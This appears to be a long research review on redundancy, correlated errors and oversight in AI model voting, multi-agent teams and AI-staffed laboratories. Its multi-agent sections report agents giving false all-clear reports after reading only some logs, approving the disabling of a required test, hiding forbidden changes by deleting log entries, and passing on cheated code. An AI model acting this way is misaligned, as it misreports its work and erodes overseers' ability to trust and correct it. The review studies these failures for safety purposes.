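In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used separate runs of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to choose each move. Each run received the strategy and the current position of the disks, and proposed the next move. The system collected proposals until one was three votes ahead of any other. It threw away answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, because these often came from confused reasoning. It completed the puzzle without a mistake.

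Without voting, a model that errs on 1 move in 1,000 would make about 1,000 mistakes in the puzzle. If the votes are independent, requiring a three-vote lead reduces the chance of a wrong move to about 1 in a billion, and the chance of any mistake in the whole puzzle to about 1 in 1,000.

Meyerson and colleagues also checked whether the errors were independent. They ran the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and no move went wrong both times. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a correlation of 0.5 would have produced about five such moves. On this task, copies of one model were close to independent checkers.

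The method works only if, at every step, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. Even in this puzzle, a few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Throwing away suspicious answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a puzzle on which voting fails much sooner. In Checkers Jumping, two rows of pieces change places by sliding and jumping. With 11 pieces on each side, voting among runs of OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of attempts. With 12, it did so in only 16%, although the solution takes just 168 moves.

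The model was nearly always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones. More votes could not help on those, because the model usually chose the wrong move. Different models had trouble with largely different moves, so a second model might have caught some of these errors. Pushkin and Abbé instead used the same model and had it plan eight moves ahead, rather than one, when the votes disagreed. This raised success with 12 pieces a side to 56%.

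In both puzzles, the researchers gave the model the strategy and told it what counted as a step. A laboratory could probably use voting in the same way for routine steps, such as transferring figures between tables. Voting would be less useful for deciding whether an experiment measures the right thing, because a model could make the same mistake on every run.

### When mixing models helps

Mixing models works best when they are about equally accurate. Chen compared votes among three runs of the best model with votes among three different models of similar accuracy. The mixed groups were right about 2.7 percentage points more often on average and did better in all 60 splits of the data.

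The advantage disappeared when the models were unequal in ability. Across all 455 groups of three that Chen could form from 15 models, the majority vote on hard questions scored about 10 points lower on average than the group's best member. Two weak models that make the same mistake can outvote a strong one.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same problem with a larger panel. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models were wrong on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote could not identify which one.

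A project at Amazon had better results. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) asked seven models from different developers whether product descriptions supported statements such as "the color is silver", running each model with three different sets of instructions. The 21 resulting judges had an average error correlation of 0.36, which makes them equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but no single judge did better than the whole panel. Three models with one set of instructions were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three sets.

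The researchers used the panel partly to choose which products a person should check. When the majority disagreed with the label an earlier program had assigned, which happened for 11% of the products, a human expert decided. An expert also reviewed 400 cases in which the panel and the program agreed, including 100 on which all 21 judges agreed, and found no mistakes in those 100. The error rate on Kohli's unanimous items was much higher, at 9%, probably because interpreting an ambiguous sentence is harder than looking up a color in a description.

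Adding weaker models can also help if they make different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. On a second set of items, about safety, accuracy rose from 67.3% to 71.3%. But on the first set, three of the leading models reached 93.3% without the small ones.

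Gorbett and colleagues are more skeptical about mixing model families. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of 15 models to judge whether a claim was true. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The two models' accuracy mattered at least as much as whether they came from different families.

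### Multiplying human and machine errors

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) defends imperfect AI safety checkers in scientific laboratories by treating a person and an AI model as independent, because they differ more than two models do. If a researcher notices 80% of hazards, an AI model notices 70%, and their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a hazard is 20% × 30% = 6%. A model that would be unsafe on its own could therefore still make the laboratory much safer.

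The conclusion is sound, but 6% is probably too low. If the researcher's and the model's errors had a correlation of 0.3, the pair would miss about 11.5% of hazards. That is still much lower than the 20% a researcher would miss alone, but the model would catch less than half of the hazards the researcher missed, instead of 70%.

Radpour points out that a model does not get tired or become used to bending the rules, which is a good reason to expect a low correlation for lapses of attention. But a hazard that is hard to recognize, such as one that safety manuals rarely mention, may be unfamiliar to both the researcher and the model. The breast-screening software in the previous section had the same weakness, since it gave its top score to far fewer of the cancers that radiologists had missed than of those they had caught.

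The calculation also assumes that the researcher stays as careful as before. Radpour acknowledges that the researcher may not, and calls uncritical deference to a wrong model the most dangerous case. If having the model reduces the researcher's detection rate from 80% to 70%, the pair misses 9% of hazards even when their errors are independent.

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) multiply the error rates of AI models together. They work at Lyzr, which sells software for building AI agents, and they cite high-reliability organizations as a template for their system. The system sends each small task to several models and takes the most common answer. They calculate that if each model is wrong 5% of the time, using five lowers the error rate to 0.11%, and they report that using up to 13 lowers it to 3.4 errors per million.

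These figures assume that errors are independent. The paper justifies this by the different random settings of each run, though it also analyzes correlated errors. Random settings can make random slips independent, but they don't prevent a mistake that a model makes on every run. If only 10% of each model's errors had a cause that affected the whole panel, the system would still be wrong at least 0.5% of the time, or 5,000 times per million, however many models it used.

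### Checks from outside the panel

Some checks do not rely on another model's judgment. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. It rejects an argument that skips a step, even though the argument may sound convincing enough to get past ten language models. Like von Neumann's vote counter, the checker is a single component on which everything depends, so its designers keep the part that applies the rules small enough for people to examine closely.

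A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. If a model mistranslates the original question into formal language, it can produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem. A person who understands the question still has to read the statement, though this is usually much less work than reading the proof.

Software tests have a similar limit, because they cover only the cases someone thought to include. They are also less independent if the same model writes the code and the tests, since it may build the same misunderstanding into both. Bun's tests were valuable partly because they were written before the translation.

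Adding a mediocre test can catch more of the bugs that a good AI reviewer misses than adding a second copy of that reviewer. Suppose the reviewer misses 10% of bugs. If the correlations that Chen measured applied to code review, adding a copy of the same model would reduce missed bugs to 8.2%, and adding an equally good but different model would reduce them to 4.8%. Adding a test that misses half of all bugs, independently of the reviewer, would reduce them to 5%.

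Without a test or an answer key, researchers can still find some shared errors by looking for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. The more consistent a model is, the fewer of its errors this method can reveal.

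Much research has no equivalent of a proof checker. A program can confirm that an analysis runs and that its arithmetic is right, but not that the experiment was worth doing or that the conclusion follows from the data. Repeating the experiment can catch a chance result, but a model that designs both versions may make the same mistake in each.

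## Do teams of AI agents neglect or spread each other's errors?

Voting among models works best when they answer separately. But companies also use AI agents in teams that divide up a task, exchange messages and build on each other's results. An agent in such a team may behave differently because others are working on the same task, as Sagan argued guards do.

Agents might shirk even though they have no career to protect or shift to get through. They learned from human text, which contains many examples of people leaving a problem to a colleague. Developers also train them to follow instructions closely, so an agent told to write one part of a program may ignore a fault in another part.

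An agent can also become less careful over a long series of tasks. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026), agents did some checking in 83% of their first ten tasks but in only 68% of later ones. Wrong or missing answers did not become more common (31% at first and 29% later), so the agents may have dropped checks they didn't need.

### When a check benefits someone else

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested a reason for shirking other than tiredness. In the paper's game, each of two agents picks an option in its own case, and one of the options is unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, and to do so it must give up a reward for its own work and pay a fee. Ting's government agencies faced a similar choice, because each bore the whole cost of its effort but received only part of the benefit.

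In one version, a scripted partner did everything right, and the pair succeeded only if the tested agent made the check. Success earned the pair 1 point, and checking reduced the agent's own reward by 0.35 points plus the fee. With a fee of 0.10, checking gave the pair a net gain of 0.55 points, but an agent that received less than 45% of the reward for success earned more by not checking.

GPT-5.6 Sol never checked when its share was just below the break-even point and always checked when it was just above. When checking left them worse off, Claude Fable 5 still checked 98% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 checked 46% of the time, although both understood the payoffs perfectly.

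Fable 5 behaved very differently without a scripted partner. At a fee of 0.15, each agent could score 0.50 if both checked and 0.35 if neither did. GPT-5.6 Sol checked 99% of the time, but Fable 5 checked only 6%. One possible reason is that the scripted partner had guaranteed that a check would be worth the fee.

Most agents at work have no private score, so the game can't show how often they shirk. But it suggests that a laboratory could cause shirking by rewarding each agent only for its own part of the work.

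### A team with nobody in charge of safety

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave teams of Claude agents the more realistic task of writing a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A manager agent split the work among eight coders. For comparison, a single agent did the whole job.

The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% goal, at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents sacrificed.

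Teams sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, so a laboratory could not have predicted the gap in one task from the gap in the other.

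Another Claude model read the transcripts to find out what had gone wrong. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, to notice that it harmed patients, and to try to fix it once they had noticed. In a statistical analysis, these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but much less on the news task. The model had access to the outcome of each run, which might have influenced its judgments, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

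The coders had done the work assigned to them, but nobody was responsible for the whole program, much as each controller over Iraq could assume that the other was responsible for the helicopters. Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways to fix this. The table shows the estimated gain over an ordinary team, across all five models, and how much of that gain came from more testing, noticing and fixing.

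| Change | Gain in sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all agents | 12.5 | 74% |
| Written safety requirements | 15.2 | 6% |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Safety lead and written requirements | 31.8 | 62% |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% |

The teams reliably matched a single agent only when they had both a safety lead and written requirements. The requirements seem to have made each coder more cautious, while the lead made sure someone tested the result.

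Ordinary review by a specialist, another coder or the manager did not close the gap. Neither did asking reviewers to look for safety problems, or telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole program. In Cymek's experiment, by contrast, people who shared a monitoring task kept up their effort when they expected individual feedback. The remedies differed somewhat, because the coders received an instruction but no feedback. Naming a lead has the drawback of making the team depend on one agent to find the faults that the others leave.

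An earlier study of similar teams shows why review may have failed. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. In one case, a coder that had written a balanced way of ranking news approved a colleague's plan to maximize misinformation. In teams that wrote business proposals, some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but the other agents ignored the concerns and then stopped writing to those who had raised them.

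The teams in this study also met business goals better than single agents did, so a company that looked only at those results might not notice a problem. With Opus 4.1, teams writing proposals scored 0.48 lower than single agents on a scale from 0 to 1 for following Anthropic's published principles. With Opus 4.5, the difference was only 0.05. But Srinivasan and colleagues later found large gaps in differently organized teams working on the sepsis task with Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

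Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap in the two OpenAI models they tested, and Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude, so the problem may be more common in Claude than in other models.

### Failing to notice

The students who failed to help in the intercom experiment had heard the seizure, but AI agents more often fail because they never notice the problem. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) gave agents their own work and left another task unassigned, such as placing an absent colleague's order before prices rose. In a study of six models, the agent had never noticed the need in 88 of 91 failures. It acted in 73 of the 76 cases where it did notice.

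Three of the models took the initiative in 92% of runs on a quiet day and 72% on a busy one. Busy nurses also skip checks, though they usually know it. A specific instruction to look through an absent colleague's orders might help an agent more than a general reminder to be responsible.

Wu and colleagues also asked agents to inspect their teammates' test logs for misconduct. One teammate had deleted entries to hide a forbidden change. The researchers recorded a false all-clear when an agent read only some of the logs but reported no deletion and made a claim about all of them.

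Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 never gave a false all-clear when they had one or four teammates, but they gave one in 21% of runs with eight teammates and in 74% with sixteen. In one run, Opus 5.5 opened four of the sixteen logs but reported on all of them. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol read every log in every run.

Further tests linked the failures to the amount of work, not to the number of colleagues who might do it. Leading models reported the deletion whenever they opened the altered log. This problem is easier to fix than inattention in people because a simple program can compare the files an agent opened with the files it makes claims about, whereas a hospital's barcode system can't detect whether a nurse read the label.

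### Following the group

*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) tested whether models stop working things out when others are involved. Each model had to find an identification number by following three linked facts through a computer log. The instructions also suggested a wrong number. In some runs, the model was told that other AI models would review its answer and correct any errors. When there were two or more reviewers, the researchers also said that the reviewers had all agreed on the wrong number.

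In eight of nine combinations of model and material, adding one reviewer with no stated opinion changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. The exception was GPT-5.4 on one set of material, where accuracy fell from 98% to 25%. The eight small changes are evidence against a bystander effect, which should have made the models careless with even one reviewer.

The reviewers' supposed agreement had a much larger effect. On material from software projects, GPT-5.4 was right every time when working alone but only 23% of the time when told that two reviewers agreed on the wrong number. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell to 59% at worst, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected. The effect is therefore closer to conformity than to the bystander effect in the paper's title. Because the reviewers did not exist, the experiment shows how models respond to reports of agreement, not how a working team would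 develop.

Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern with teammates who sent messages. When one teammate asked Opus 5.5 to approve switching off a required test, it agreed in 22% of runs. It agreed in 43% when fifteen other teammates supported the request, but in only 8% when the fifteen were neutral. The opinions of other agents seem to matter more than their presence. The three leading models from OpenAI and Google never approved the request.

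Models may still conform less than people. In experiments by the psychologist Solomon Asch, people placed in a group that unanimously gave a wrong answer went along with it 32% of the time. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), six models that could usually solve the tasks conformed 10.4% of the time. But each model conformed most on the tasks that were hardest for it, where a research team most needs a second opinion.

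*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that wrong agreement misled models more effectively than right agreement corrected them. It recommends that agents check each other's answers against the original material rather than count them as votes. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* adds that unanimous agreement on an unfamiliar question should be a warning sign.

Discussion also makes answers more alike. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had 30 copies of a small model solve arithmetic problems and then revise their answers. When each copy saw only its own earlier answer, the copies' answers varied about as much as those of six independent agents. When the copies read each other's answers, the equivalent number of independent agents fell to 1.8.

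Many copies corrected themselves, and less variety does no harm if everyone moves to the right answer. But copies that saw only their own answers improved almost as much, so most of the improvement came from looking at the problem again. Teams of different models kept more variety. These experiments used mostly small models, so larger ones may gain more from discussion.

Independent double checks, the remedy used with human staff, are easier to enforce with AI agents, because a laboratory can keep each agent from seeing the others' answers until it has recorded its own.

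### How errors pass through a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. It reports that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked separately and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate how much extra work came from failures of coordination, not how many more tasks failed. The last column of the table gives the share of tasks that failed.

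| Structure | Reported growth in errors | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 53.4% |
| Separate agents, nobody compares their answers | 17.2 | 63.0% |
| Agents debate with each other | 7.8 | 52.3% |
| Coordinator directs the others | 4.4 | 53.7% |
| Coordinator, and agents also message each other | 5.1 | 54.8% |

Separate agents failed about 1.2 times as often as one agent, not 17 times as often. The growth figure had no significant relationship with success once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams. All the structures had the same total computing budget, so each team member had less computing power than a single agent.

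The results behind these averages varied widely with the kind of task. A coordinated team solved 63% of financial analysis tasks, compared with 35% for one agent, because its members could research different questions at the same time. In a planning game where each step depended on the last, one agent succeeded 57% of the time, while the teams succeeded 17% to 35% of the time.

The coordinator's clearest benefit was fewer omissions. Agents working alone left out information they had already established in about 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8% for teams with a coordinator. Kim, Gu and colleagues built their classification of errors on one by Cemri and colleagues (2025), who identified 14 kinds of failure in teams of AI agents. These fall into three groups: poor design or instructions, agents working at cross-purposes, and inadequate verification. Extra checkers directly address only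 inadequate verification.

A coordinator can also spread an error. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), errors quickly reached most of the team when messages passed through a central agent, and spread more slowly when agents communicated without one. The two studies are compatible because a coordinator can stop an error by checking what it receives, but can pass the error to everyone if it accepts it. A team that acts on each message immediately is tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, with little time for anyone to object.

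A warning can also weaken as it passes from agent to agent. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) gives the example of a document that nobody may share outside the company before a security review. The first agent records that the approval is missing. By the end, the notes describe the approval as a formality that can wait until after the deadline. A program that blocked unauthorized actions greatly reduced forbidden sharing but left the misleading notes for the next agent to read.

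Agents also inherit errors when they take over unfinished work. Wu and colleagues had leading models continue sessions in which a weaker model had cheated or written a false record. The leading models handled 81% of these sessions properly, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. In 44 of 165 coding sessions, the cheat was still in the final code. An agent that takes over a session also inherits its predecessor's explanation, whereas the newcomer at Three Mile Island may have benefited from a fresh view.

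Showing the new agent exactly what its predecessor had changed helped mainly with one kind of cheating. Altered tests survived in 1 of 18 runs, down from 17. But code written to give a wrong answer that satisfied a faulty test still survived in 16 of 24 runs, down from 22. The new agent could see the change but often accepted the reason given for it.

### Do backups make agents bolder?

None of these experiments measured overcompensation, in which an agent takes bigger risks because it has a backup. Shehata and Li came close when they told models that a reviewer would correct their errors, but they measured accuracy, not risk-taking.

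*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) studied risk-taking in pairs. Agents moved toward their partner's choices about as much as people did, and giving an agent a simple personality changed how much risk it took. Agents' statements about their own responsibility were only weakly related to how far they compromised. Asking agents would therefore be a poor way to find out whether a backup makes them less careful.

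A direct test would be cheap. Researchers could ask agents to repair a live database, tell only some of them that a second agent will review each change, and count how many in each group make changes without testing them first. Agents who expect a review could reasonably take some extra risk if the reviewer is good. Adding the reviewer would do harm only if the agents' extra mistakes outnumbered the ones the reviewer caught.

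## What does each theory predict for a laboratory staffed mostly by AI?

Suppose AI agents do most of the research at a laboratory that develops AI models. One agent proposes a flawed change to how the laboratory trains its next model. Two AI reviewers and one person check every proposed change to training, and any of them can stop it. Each misses 10% of flaws.

Suppose two AI reviewers and a person check every change, and each misses 10% of flaws. If they miss flaws independently, 1 flawed change in 1,000 gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if the AI reviewers are copies of the same model, half of each one's misses might come from a shared blind spot. By the beta-factor formula, 5.25% of flaws would then get past both AI reviewers instead of 1%, and about 1 flaw in 190 would also get past the person. If the person comes to trust the AI reviewers and starts to miss 40% of flaws, about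 1 in 48 gets through.

| Reviewers | Flawed changes that get through |
|---|---|
| Two AI reviewers and a person, all independent | 1 in 1,000 |
| The AI reviewers share half their misses | 1 in 190 |
| The person also misses 40% instead of 10% | 1 in 48 |
| The laboratory then adds a third copy of the AI reviewer | 1 in 50 |

The third copy hardly helps because it has the same blind spot as the first two. Returning the person's miss rate to 10% would stop three quarters of the flaws that now get through.

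Even the weakened review catches more flaws than one careful person, who would let through 1 in 10. If the person approved everything unread, the two AI reviewers would still let through only 1 in 19. But the laboratory might use the extra protection to work faster. A careful person who saw 100 flawed changes a year would let 10 through. If the laboratory made eight times as many changes, with the same share of flaws, the three reviewers would let through about 17 of the 800 flawed changes.

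The percentages are invented, but each theory can be applied to them. Landau, the Berkeley researchers, Perrow and Sagan were not writing about AI research, so their predictions for such a laboratory have to be derived from their theories. A few recent papers derive some of these predictions.

### Cheap copies and useful differences

Landau's argument implies that an AI laboratory could be unusually good at catching errors, because a second model can review a paper for less than a dollar. Extra reviewers reveal errors only if they differ from one another, so the argument also implies that the laboratory would do better with different models than with more copies of one.

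For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found 71 for about 30 cents a paper. All the systems together found 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

This supports Landau's condition that duplicates must differ, but different models still missed some of the same errors. If the 11 systems on Litvak's list had missed errors independently, together they would almost certainly have found all 100. The seven errors they all missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the authors' statement that they had reported everything they measured, and no system flagged the omission.

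Somebody also has to read the reviews. The 11 systems made more than 3,600 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak did not check how many were right. Landau's theory therefore implies that a laboratory would lose some of its ability to find errors if it cut its human staff to the minimum. People differ from the models more than the models differ from each other, so they have the best chance of noticing what every model overlooks.

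The theory would be in doubt if laboratories that used several models found no more errors than laboratories that used one model with the same computing budget. It would also be in doubt if a laboratory cut its human reviewers to the minimum and the number of errors discovered after release did not rise.

### A few people with time to spare

High-reliability research suggests that a laboratory could manage with few people, just as an aircraft carrier manages without room for a second crew. If the comparison holds, the laboratory's staff would need spare time, practice in neighboring jobs and the authority to stop work.

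The smaller the staff, the more spare time each person needs to cover for an absent colleague. A laboratory that cuts its supervisors to save money, however, will be tempted to fill the remaining people's days with work.

Programmers seem to be losing this spare time. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), some report that AI has increased the amount of code while the number of reviewers has stayed the same, and one predicts that human review will become "performative". In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield measured human review in public AI projects from 224 organizations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines fell by 64% for code with signs of AI use and by 54% for other code.

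Yet for code without signs of AI use, the share of changes that a person reviewed stayed at about 80%, so a manager who counted reviews would have seen no decline. The typical regular contributor was also submitting nearly three times as much code, so reviewers may have written as many comments in total as before. The figures fit the explanation that reviewers were short of time at least as well as the explanation that they had become less careful.

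The authority to stop work is easier to provide. Pausing a training run usually harms nobody, so a laboratory can give this authority to many people, as the carriers did. It could also give it to AI agents, but more agents would raise more false alarms. If ten agents each object to 5% of sound changes, independently of each other, together they will block about 40% of them. Managers who faced that many delays would probably take the authority away.

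The Berkeley researchers thought the practices they saw might be necessary for high reliability but not sufficient. A single good exception would count against the idea that they are necessary, such as a laboratory that had very few serious errors or near misses over many years even though its supervisors were always busy, knew only their own projects and could not stop a run.

### More agents and faster cycles

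Perrow classed research and development firms as complex but loosely coupled. Their researchers can wait for a colleague, repeat an experiment or drop a project, so they usually have time to think about an odd result before anyone relies on it. Perrow's theory implies that AI could make such a firm both complex and tightly coupled, like a nuclear plant.

A larger team of agents has many more possible interactions, and faster work leaves less time to intervene. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), automated researchers trained models in runs of about 30 minutes, which allowed them to try hundreds of ideas. If each run builds on the last, a mistaken result can affect 16 more runs during an eight-hour night.

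*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) makes the related prediction that bad behavior can spread faster among agents that are too close and too similar, which it calls strong coupling. This is closer to common-mode failure than to Perrow's tight coupling, but a laboratory could have both problems.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who applies Perrow's theory to a particular use of AI has to explain the relevant interactions. The number of agents alone does not show that a laboratory is prone to normal accidents. In one such interaction, an agent might add documents to the training data while another, working from yesterday's list of that data, uses the same documents to write a test. Each does its task correctly, and a reviewer who looked at either change alone would find nothing wrong, but the next model scores well on the test because its training data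 included the answers.

A laboratory can loosen the coupling more easily than a reactor's operators can. It can wait a day before letting other work depend on a change, and keep old versions so that it can undo mistakes. But this gives up some of the speed that made the agents attractive. In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) also warn that monitoring agents takes more resources as a system expands.

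A laboratory could test Perrow's theory by counting the incidents that arose from unforeseen interactions per 1,000 changes. If that rate did not rise when the number of agents and the pace of work increased tenfold, that would be evidence against the theory's prediction. A single accident, or a single year without one, would be weak evidence either way.

### Reviewers who trust the AI

Sagan's argument implies that visible layers of AI review will make people less attentive and encourage the laboratory to work faster. Patel and colleagues similarly warn that the high reliability of their own system of voting agents may lead people to rely on it too much.

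One reason to expect this is that the person would rarely find a flaw. Suppose 1 change in 10 is flawed and the two AI reviewers miss 5.25% of the flaws. Then about 1 in 170 of the changes that reach the person is flawed, so someone who reviews ten changes a day would receive a flawed one about every 17 working days.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for signs of declining attention among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code in 2025. They approved 30.1% of the changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. Their comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. Approvals of human-written code for the same projects went down over the same months.

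The agents also received updates that year, so reviewers may have approved more of their code because it was better. Yu and colleagues consider declining attention more likely, because the reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. But better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, so this pattern fits both explanations. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found a change in reviewers' behavior, but not the decline in their language expected from earlier research.

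Both studies concern people who review an AI author's work, whereas Sagan's argument is about people who know that someone else is also checking. A laboratory could test his argument by planting flaws in proposed changes and telling only some of the human reviewers that AI has already checked them. If both groups found equally many flaws, and the laboratory did not start approving riskier changes or allowing less time for review, the evidence would count against Sagan. If human reviewers paid less attention, that would show that the AI reviewers did harm only if more flaws also got past the human and AI reviewers combined.

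### Can a laboratory learn from an aircraft carrier?

Skeptics doubt that high-reliability practices suit AI research at all. Carrier crews land aircraft thousands of times and find out within seconds whether each landing worked. A laboratory makes few large training runs and may not discover a flaw for months. At four such runs a year, five years without a disaster amount to only 20 trials. Even if each run had a 14% chance of ending in disaster, the laboratory would have about a 5% chance of completing all 20 without one.

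Checklists suit familiar tasks like preparing an airliner for takeoff, but researchers often do things nobody has done before. If managers impose burdensome practices that don't fit the work, staff may follow them only for show and get used to ignoring safety rules.

Feedback is especially poor in alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems act as their developers intend. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, explains why. Scientists usually correct mistakes through further experiments, but a laboratory cannot safely release a powerful model to see whether it does harm. It has to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests on weaker models, and people are often bad at judging how much that evidence proves.

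Bowkis and colleagues add two problems that human organizations have in a milder form. First, developers train AI agents to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be ones people don't notice. The person in the review example might therefore miss far more than 10% of an agent's flaws without being careless. Second, a laboratory may draw an overconfident conclusion from many sound studies if it treats them as independent when they share the same models, data and assumptions.

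Other researchers argue that the lessons still apply. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, point out that people often knew about the hazards before famous disasters, but their organizations did not act. On this view, the novelty of AI matters less than familiar problems like constant time pressure and reluctance to pass on bad news. They also warn against multiplying the small failure probabilities of individual parts and then dismissing the risk because the result looks tiny.

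Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, compare AI companies with NASA before the Challenger accident. Normalization of deviance is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how people come to accept a dangerous practice because nothing has gone wrong so far. Barkett and colleagues concede that what is publicly known about AI companies fits this pattern but also fits organizations that are learning. To tell the two apart, they propose looking at what prompts a company to revise its safety policies. They expect a company that is learning to revise them when it gets new safety information, and one that is normalizing deviance to revise them in response to its competitors.

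Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, takes a middle position. Navaie argues that alignment research cannot adopt aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, because it has no long accident record and no well-defined list of ways to fail, but that it can still demand stronger evidence when an error would do more harm. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is small and only one person assessed it, but the result suggests that such checks are uncommon.

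These are mostly arguments from analogy, and none rests on a comparison between laboratories that adopted high-reliability practices and laboratories that did not. The skeptics' objection applies more to large training runs, which are rare, than to code reviews and half-hour experiments, which happen often enough for a laboratory to learn from its mistakes. Some practices also need little repetition. For example, a laboratory can give a researcher the authority to stop a dangerous run even if it has never done a similar run before.

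Researchers can borrow the terms of high reliability theory without reproducing the practices they describe. Patel and colleagues, for example, describe combining several agents' answers by consensus as a form of deference to expertise, but a majority vote would overrule a lone expert. Xian and colleagues suggest more practical ways to apply the theory's principles to agents that write code. To make an agent preoccupied with failure, for instance, they would give it the highest reward only when the whole program works. They also caution that a group of AI agents can't simply adopt the structure of a human organization.

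### Testing reviewers with planted errors

AI laboratories can test their reviewers thousands of times, which gives them a large advantage over carriers and hospitals. A nurse gets tired and may remember an earlier test, but a laboratory can start each AI review afresh. If two AI reviewers both miss 5.25% of flaws, a test with 1,000 planted flaws would usually give an estimate between about 4% and 7%. Yang and Park used far fewer trials to estimate how dependent human errors are.

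Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors, ranging from subtle to blatant, in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Given the same instructions, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found. Two smaller models adapted for reviewing papers found less than 3%. On unaltered papers, most systems had false-positive rates below 10%. A laboratory can use a test like this to reject a useless reviewer before relying on it.

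Judging whether an experiment makes sense is harder than finding a wrong number. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, made 1,858 pairs of machine-learning experiments, each with a published design and a slightly altered version containing a serious flaw. When the best models saw both designs, they chose the sound one 86% to 88% of the time. When models rated each design separately, the best of them gave the sound design the higher rating only 69% of the time. Guessing would give 50% in both cases.

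Reviewers in a laboratory usually see only one design, so the lower figure is more relevant. The models often noticed the flaw but excused it as standard practice, or preferred the flawed design because it was more detailed. Two models did better when the researchers told them that one design contained a flaw. This supports telling reviewers to look for faults, as Sumner did when translating Bun. The scores may understate the models' ability somewhat, because Ebadian and colleagues removed the easiest pairs and estimate that about 14% of those left have no clear flaw.

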